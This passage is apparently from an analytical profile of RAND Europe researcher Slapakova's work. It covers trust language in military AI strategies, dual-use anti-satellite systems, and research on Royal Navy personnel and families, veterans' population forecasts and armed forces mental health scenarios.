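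The objection to the promise is convincing, because nobody can know in advance that a system will deserve trust, and a strategy that treats that trust as certain leaves little room for deciding not to deploy one. The foreword to the strategy's follow-up, the Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025* (2024), calls faster delivery essential to keeping the Navy's advantage, which adds to this impression.

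The wider argument is harder to establish. The Navy also says it must adapt its testing, make systems explainable and keep humans in command, which are reasonable ways to find out whether a machine deserves trust. Some American documents call for trust that matches what a system can do, which could mean less trust as well as more. Decisions about whom to fight belong mainly to governments, so leaving them out of a navy's technology strategy does not show that anyone is hiding them. *Trusting technology to wage war* also acknowledges that it does not trace how the language affects military practice or policy.

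The article is about the armed forces' own documents, not RAND's reports for the Navy, so it does not show that Slapakova and her co-authors wrote about trust in the same way. It is more relevant to her Encompass commentary, where she presents doubts about reliability as holding back the use of AI and welcomes the EU's emphasis on trustworthy AI as a way forward. The EU's ethics guidelines use similar language, defining trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and the article criticises this language as a way to avoid the difficult politics of binding regulation.

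That criticism only partly applies to her. She was writing in support of a binding law, and she asked for risk assessments and better evidence, both of which could give people reasons to withhold trust. But she treats trust mostly as a step towards adoption, and she says little about what a border agency should do if its system proves untrustworthy.

### Space and foreign policy

RAND lists *Strategic and Legal Implications of Emerging Dual-Use ASAT Systems* among Slapakova's publications for 2021. ASAT stands for anti-satellite, and a dual-use system has both civilian and military uses. For instance, a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. Such systems are difficult to regulate because a ban on the hardware would also stop the repairs, and a ban on hostile use depends on judging the operator's intentions.

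*Future Uses of Space Out to 2050* (2022) covers threats and opportunities for the UK's National Space Strategy. Its time horizon extends ten years beyond that of the battlefield study, which had already included satellites among its six groups of technologies.

The third item is written evidence from 2021 for the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry *Tech and the Future of UK Foreign Policy*. Slapakova helped write it, but RAND Europe submitted it in its own name.

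## Research on military personnel, veterans and families

Slapakova's publications shifted unevenly towards military personnel, veterans and families. Of the five entries for 2022 on RAND's list, one is about diversity in the armed forces, and the Australian navy report on human-machine teaming is partly about the workforce. Two of the three entries for 2023 are about the finances of military families. In 2024, five of the six entries cover the information environment or defence budgets, and the other is about veterans from outside the UK. All entries since then are about the armed forces community.

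Publication dates lag behind the work, however. Slapakova, Galley and colleagues began collecting data for *Meeting the Needs of the Royal Navy and Royal Marines Community* (2026) in June 2024, so she was already working on personnel while her publications still covered a mix of topics. Her shift towards personnel research may reflect what clients wanted as much as what interested her.

### Diversity, careers and family finances

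*Leveraging diversity for military effectiveness* (2022) is about diversity, inclusion and belonging in the British and American forces. The title presents diversity as a way to make a force more effective, which is a separate argument from fairness to recruits. The Royal Navy has changed slowly. Slapakova and colleagues report that in 2025 women made up about 14% of regular (full-time) personnel in the Navy and 2% in the Royal Marines, and that 91% of regulars across the two were White British.

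RAND also lists *Defence Guidance for Integrated Working* (2023), which from its title is practical advice rather than a study of personnel.

The Haythornthwaite Review, which Slapakova had supported, came out on 19 June 2023 as *Agency and Agility*. RAND Europe's contribution included modelling and analysis. One of the review's ideas is the "zig-zag career", in which people move between full-time service, the reserves and civilian work, or join from outside later in their careers. Slapakova and her co-authors used the idea in their naval study. They expect younger generations to want more varied careers and shorter periods of service, and think families' needs may change more quickly as a result.

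Nine days after the review, RAND published *Examining the financial stability of UK military families*, an exploratory analysis by Slapakova, Kristin Thue and Luke Huxtable. Huxtable had worked with her on the Frontex study. A companion summary contains recommendations for policy and practice.

The naval study later covered some of the same topics. Serving personnel and their partners reported medium financial well-being, with junior Marines doing somewhat better. In interviews, families blamed financial pressure on rising living costs, expensive childcare and military pay that had fallen behind. Service life also adds to the pressure. When a sailor is away for months, the partner looks after the children alone and may struggle to find a job that fits around them, so the household may have to live on one income.

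Slapakova's DSEI panel was about shortages of people and skills. She and her colleagues write that problems with recruitment and retention had already made the Royal Navy less ready for operations and put more pressure on the sailors who stayed. They also expect the navy to need different skills as it adopts more uncrewed and autonomous systems.

### Leaving the forces and the Armed Forces Covenant

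RAND Europe researchers worked with QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, on *Understanding the Transition from Military to Civilian Life* (2025). The report examines how the process of leaving works in the Army, Navy and Air Force, how the forces explain it to leavers and their families, and what those people think of it. It also covers progress over the previous ten years, the problems that remain and the cost of not solving them.

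A separate 2025 report covers the cost of bad transitions to civilian life. Any estimate depends on a difficult judgement about which later problems, such as unemployment, the transition caused and which would have happened anyway.

Slapakova wrote another report from the project, *Navigating the external environment for military-to-civilian transition*, with Kiran Suman-Chauhan. It covers conditions outside the forces' control, including the cost-of-living crisis and housing that fewer people can afford. Under these conditions, someone who prepares well to leave the forces can still be unable to pay the rent near a new job.

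Four more reports from 2025 concern the Armed Forces Covenant. The main one, *Our Community, Our Covenant and beyond*, examines progress in carrying out the pledge and how it works in different places. A second presents case studies, a third describes local approaches, and a fourth covers improvements at local, regional and national level.

The naval study helps to explain the local focus. About three-quarters of Navy and Marine regulars are based in the south of England, many of them in Hampshire and Devon, so a council there may have thousands of military families to support while another has very few. Slapakova and colleagues advise charities in areas with many naval families to work with local authorities on services and infrastructure, for example through Covenant partnerships.

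### Life in the Navy and Marines

Greenwich Hospital, a Crown body that supports the naval community, paid for the naval study. It commissioned the research with the Royal Air Force Benevolent Fund because studies of all three services tend to draw most participants from the Army.

The team surveyed 416 serving sailors and Marines and 183 partners, then interviewed 11 serving personnel and 22 partners. They also interviewed 33 former personnel and eight of their partners. Participants volunteered after seeing advertisements from employers, charities and military networks, so people who already needed help may have been more likely to take part. This is less of a concern because more than half of the survey respondents had not used any support in the previous five years. The Navy sample was also older and more senior than the Navy as a whole, and all the interviewed partners of serving personnel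 were women.

Long separations were the main difficulty. Some families also spent the working week apart so that the children could stay at one school or the partner could keep a job. Partners described loneliness and a loss of control over their lives, and several said the forces still assumed that one parent would stay at home. Most serving interviewees were nevertheless positive about their careers, whereas in the Ministry of Defence's much larger 2025 attitude survey, only 32% of Navy personnel and 33% of Marines were satisfied with service life, compared with 44% in the Army.

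Several interviewees thought deployments were becoming longer and less predictable because of crew shortages and heavier demands on the fleet. One sailor said that people leave every year because they cannot face another eight months away. If many sailors leave for that reason, long deployments worsen the crew shortages, which lengthen deployments further.

### Forecasting the armed forces community

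In 2024 the Royal British Legion, an armed forces charity, commissioned RAND Europe to forecast the size and make-up of the whole armed forces community to 2045. The charity had campaigned for a census question about military service, and the 2021/22 census included one for the first time. According to *RAND Europe Reports*, the charity's summary of the research, Great Britain had over 2 million veterans at the time of the census and an estimated 1.7 million in 2025. The number is projected to fall to around 1.1 million by 2045.

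By these figures, the number of veterans falls by roughly 300,000 in the first three or four years and 600,000 in the next twenty. The decline slows because the oldest generation accounts for so much of it. Britain stopped conscripting men in the early 1960s, and those who served under conscription are now over 80. About half of veterans were probably under 65 by 2025, and the researchers expect only the 16–29 age group to grow. They also expect more veterans to be women, to come from ethnic minorities or to be from outside the UK.

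The charity describes these as the sector's first detailed forecasts. The Ministry of Defence's *Population Projections UK Armed Forces Veterans residing in Great Britain* (2019) had already covered veterans by age and gender up to 2028. RAND Europe's forecasts extend much further into the future and also cover serving personnel, families and the bereaved.

Slapakova and colleagues explain their forecasting method in the naval study, which runs to 2040. They used a stocks-and-flows model, which starts with the number of people in a group (the stock), adds those who enter and subtracts those who leave or die (the flows):

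people next year = people this year + people entering − people leaving or dying

When a sailor leaves the regular Navy, the model moves one person from the regulars to either the veterans or the part-time Volunteer Reserves.

The researchers first projected the numbers of joiners and leavers from 12 years of official data. They modelled joiners as a number but leavers as a rate, because a larger force usually loses more people each year. They fitted 7,000 trend lines to the data to get an average and a range of likely results. They also kept the flows close to their historical limits so that short trends would not produce unrealistic figures by 2040. The report gives this bound as 95% in the methods chapter but 90% in the annex.

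| Royal Navy and Royal Marines | 2024 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 32,000 | 27,000–35,000 | 25,000–36,000 | 24,000–37,000 |
| Volunteer Reserves | 3,300 | 2,000–4,300 | 1,600–4,600 | 1,300–4,900 |
| Former personnel | 400,000 | 330,000–350,000 | 290,000–310,000 | 260,000–280,000 |

The number of former personnel falls from 400,000 in 2024 to about 340,000 in 2030, the middle of the forecast range. Deaths must therefore exceed the number of new veterans by about 60,000 over six years, or 10,000 a year. If, for illustration, 3,000 people became naval veterans each year, there would have to be about 13,000 deaths a year.

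The starting figure of 400,000 is uncertain because the age groups for 2024 add up to about 436,000, and the report does not explain the difference. With the higher figure, the net loss by 2030 would be about 96,000, or 16,000 a year.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026), the armed forces had 182,980 personnel on 1 July 2026, 2,210 more than a year earlier.

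The ranges for former personnel are narrow partly because of the assumptions behind them. The researchers applied the death rates of the general population in England and Wales, adjusted for age and gender, and held them constant until 2040. They also had to assume that the Navy's share of all veterans had stayed the same over time, because most of the data does not separate the services. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but an error in either could change the total by more than the ranges in the table allow for.

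For serving personnel, the researchers considered official plans as well as the model. The number of men joining the Volunteer Reserves below officer rank fell from 790 in 2016 to 190 in 2023, and the reserves would shrink substantially if that trend continued. But government policy is to expand them, so the researchers expect 3,500 to 4,500 part-time personnel in 2040. They consider the Navy's own target, equivalent to about 33,700 people in total, the best guide to the future number of regulars.

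This is sensible, since governments can change recruitment and pay when numbers fall, but it makes those two forecasts depend heavily on the forces meeting their targets. The shortages described in the same report give some reason to doubt that they will. Recruitment and retention did improve in 2025, too late for the model to include. A planned law to remove the distinction between regulars and reservists would make the old categories harder to use.

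The Royal British Legion project also included a forecast of health and care needs. In *Forecasting the support needs of the veteran community in Great Britain*, Galley and Slapakova (2026) estimate that between 32% and 44% of veterans had a disability in 2025, or roughly 540,000 to 750,000 people, depending on the data source. The charity expects around 300,000 disabled veterans in 2045, so the total could fall by almost half or more.

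Charities cannot simply cut their services in proportion. Galley and Slapakova expect less need for help with old age, but possibly more need for help with disability, especially mental health problems, among younger veterans and partners. About 19% of veterans' partners provide unpaid care, a higher share than among civilians of the same age. The data was too limited to forecast most other needs.

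The third part of the project, *Estimating the current and future size of the UK bereaved Armed Forces* (Galley and Slapakova, 2026), provides the first estimates of bereavement in the whole community. Official statistics count only relatives who receive compensation after a death related to service. The researchers estimate that about 100,000 people a year lose a veteran in their family or are veterans who lose a relative, and that this will fall to about 50,000 by 2045. Among serving personnel and their families, they expect fewer than 300 people a year to be bereaved. A war could raise that number sharply, by an amount that is hard to predict from peacetime trends.

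### Mental health scenarios to 2045

Slapakova was the lead author of another 2026 study, *Future scenarios for mental health in the UK Armed Forces community*, which looks at what might happen if present trends do not continue. RAND's Elizabeth Moisan was one of her co-authors. RAND Europe's futures centre carried out the research with Combat Stress, a charity for veterans' mental health, and the Forces in Mind Trust paid for it.

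The Centre for Evidence's *Future scenarios for mental health support within the UK Armed Forces Community* describes the plan for the work, which had two phases. The first was horizon scanning, in which researchers used data, published work and interviews with experts to look for developments that could affect mental health or its treatment. In the second, they built scenarios from different ways the most important factors could turn out.

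The research produced five scenarios and a list of ten uncertainties, according to *New report explores how Armed Forces mental health needs could shift*, an announcement from Cobseo, the confederation of British service charities. The uncertainties include staff shortages, how often the forces deploy, public health crises and changes in technology. In one scenario, the world is fairly peaceful but Britain has fewer people of working age. Others feature climate change, public health crises or more conflict involving British forces. Several scenarios could happen at once or in quick succession.

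A charity can use the scenarios to test a plan, such as closing some services because the number of veterans is falling. The population forecast supports that decision if trends continue. With the conflict scenario, the charity would consider whether it could reopen the services quickly after a war, and with the scenario with fewer workers, it would consider who would staff them. It might then decide to keep a smaller service that it could expand.

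The charity cannot use the scenarios to work out how many therapists to hire in 2035, or how likely a war is. The five scenarios also cover only a small part of what could happen, so the charity could prepare for all of them and still face a different future. If each of the ten uncertainties had just two possible outcomes, there would be 1,024 combinations.

In *New funding awarded to forecast the future role of charity mental health*, the Forces in Mind Trust promised a "forecast" of how mental health in the armed forces community would change. Cobseo later stressed that the scenarios are not predictions and that charities should not plan around a single expected future. Developing scenarios is the more realistic aim, given how little data exists for forecasting mental health needs.

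Slapakova says in the same announcement that the study "clearly demonstrates the value" of futures research for armed forces charities, which is a strong claim for a newly published report. Combat Stress says the work is already informing its long-term strategy, but better evidence would be charities that changed their plans because of the scenarios and then coped better with an unexpected event.
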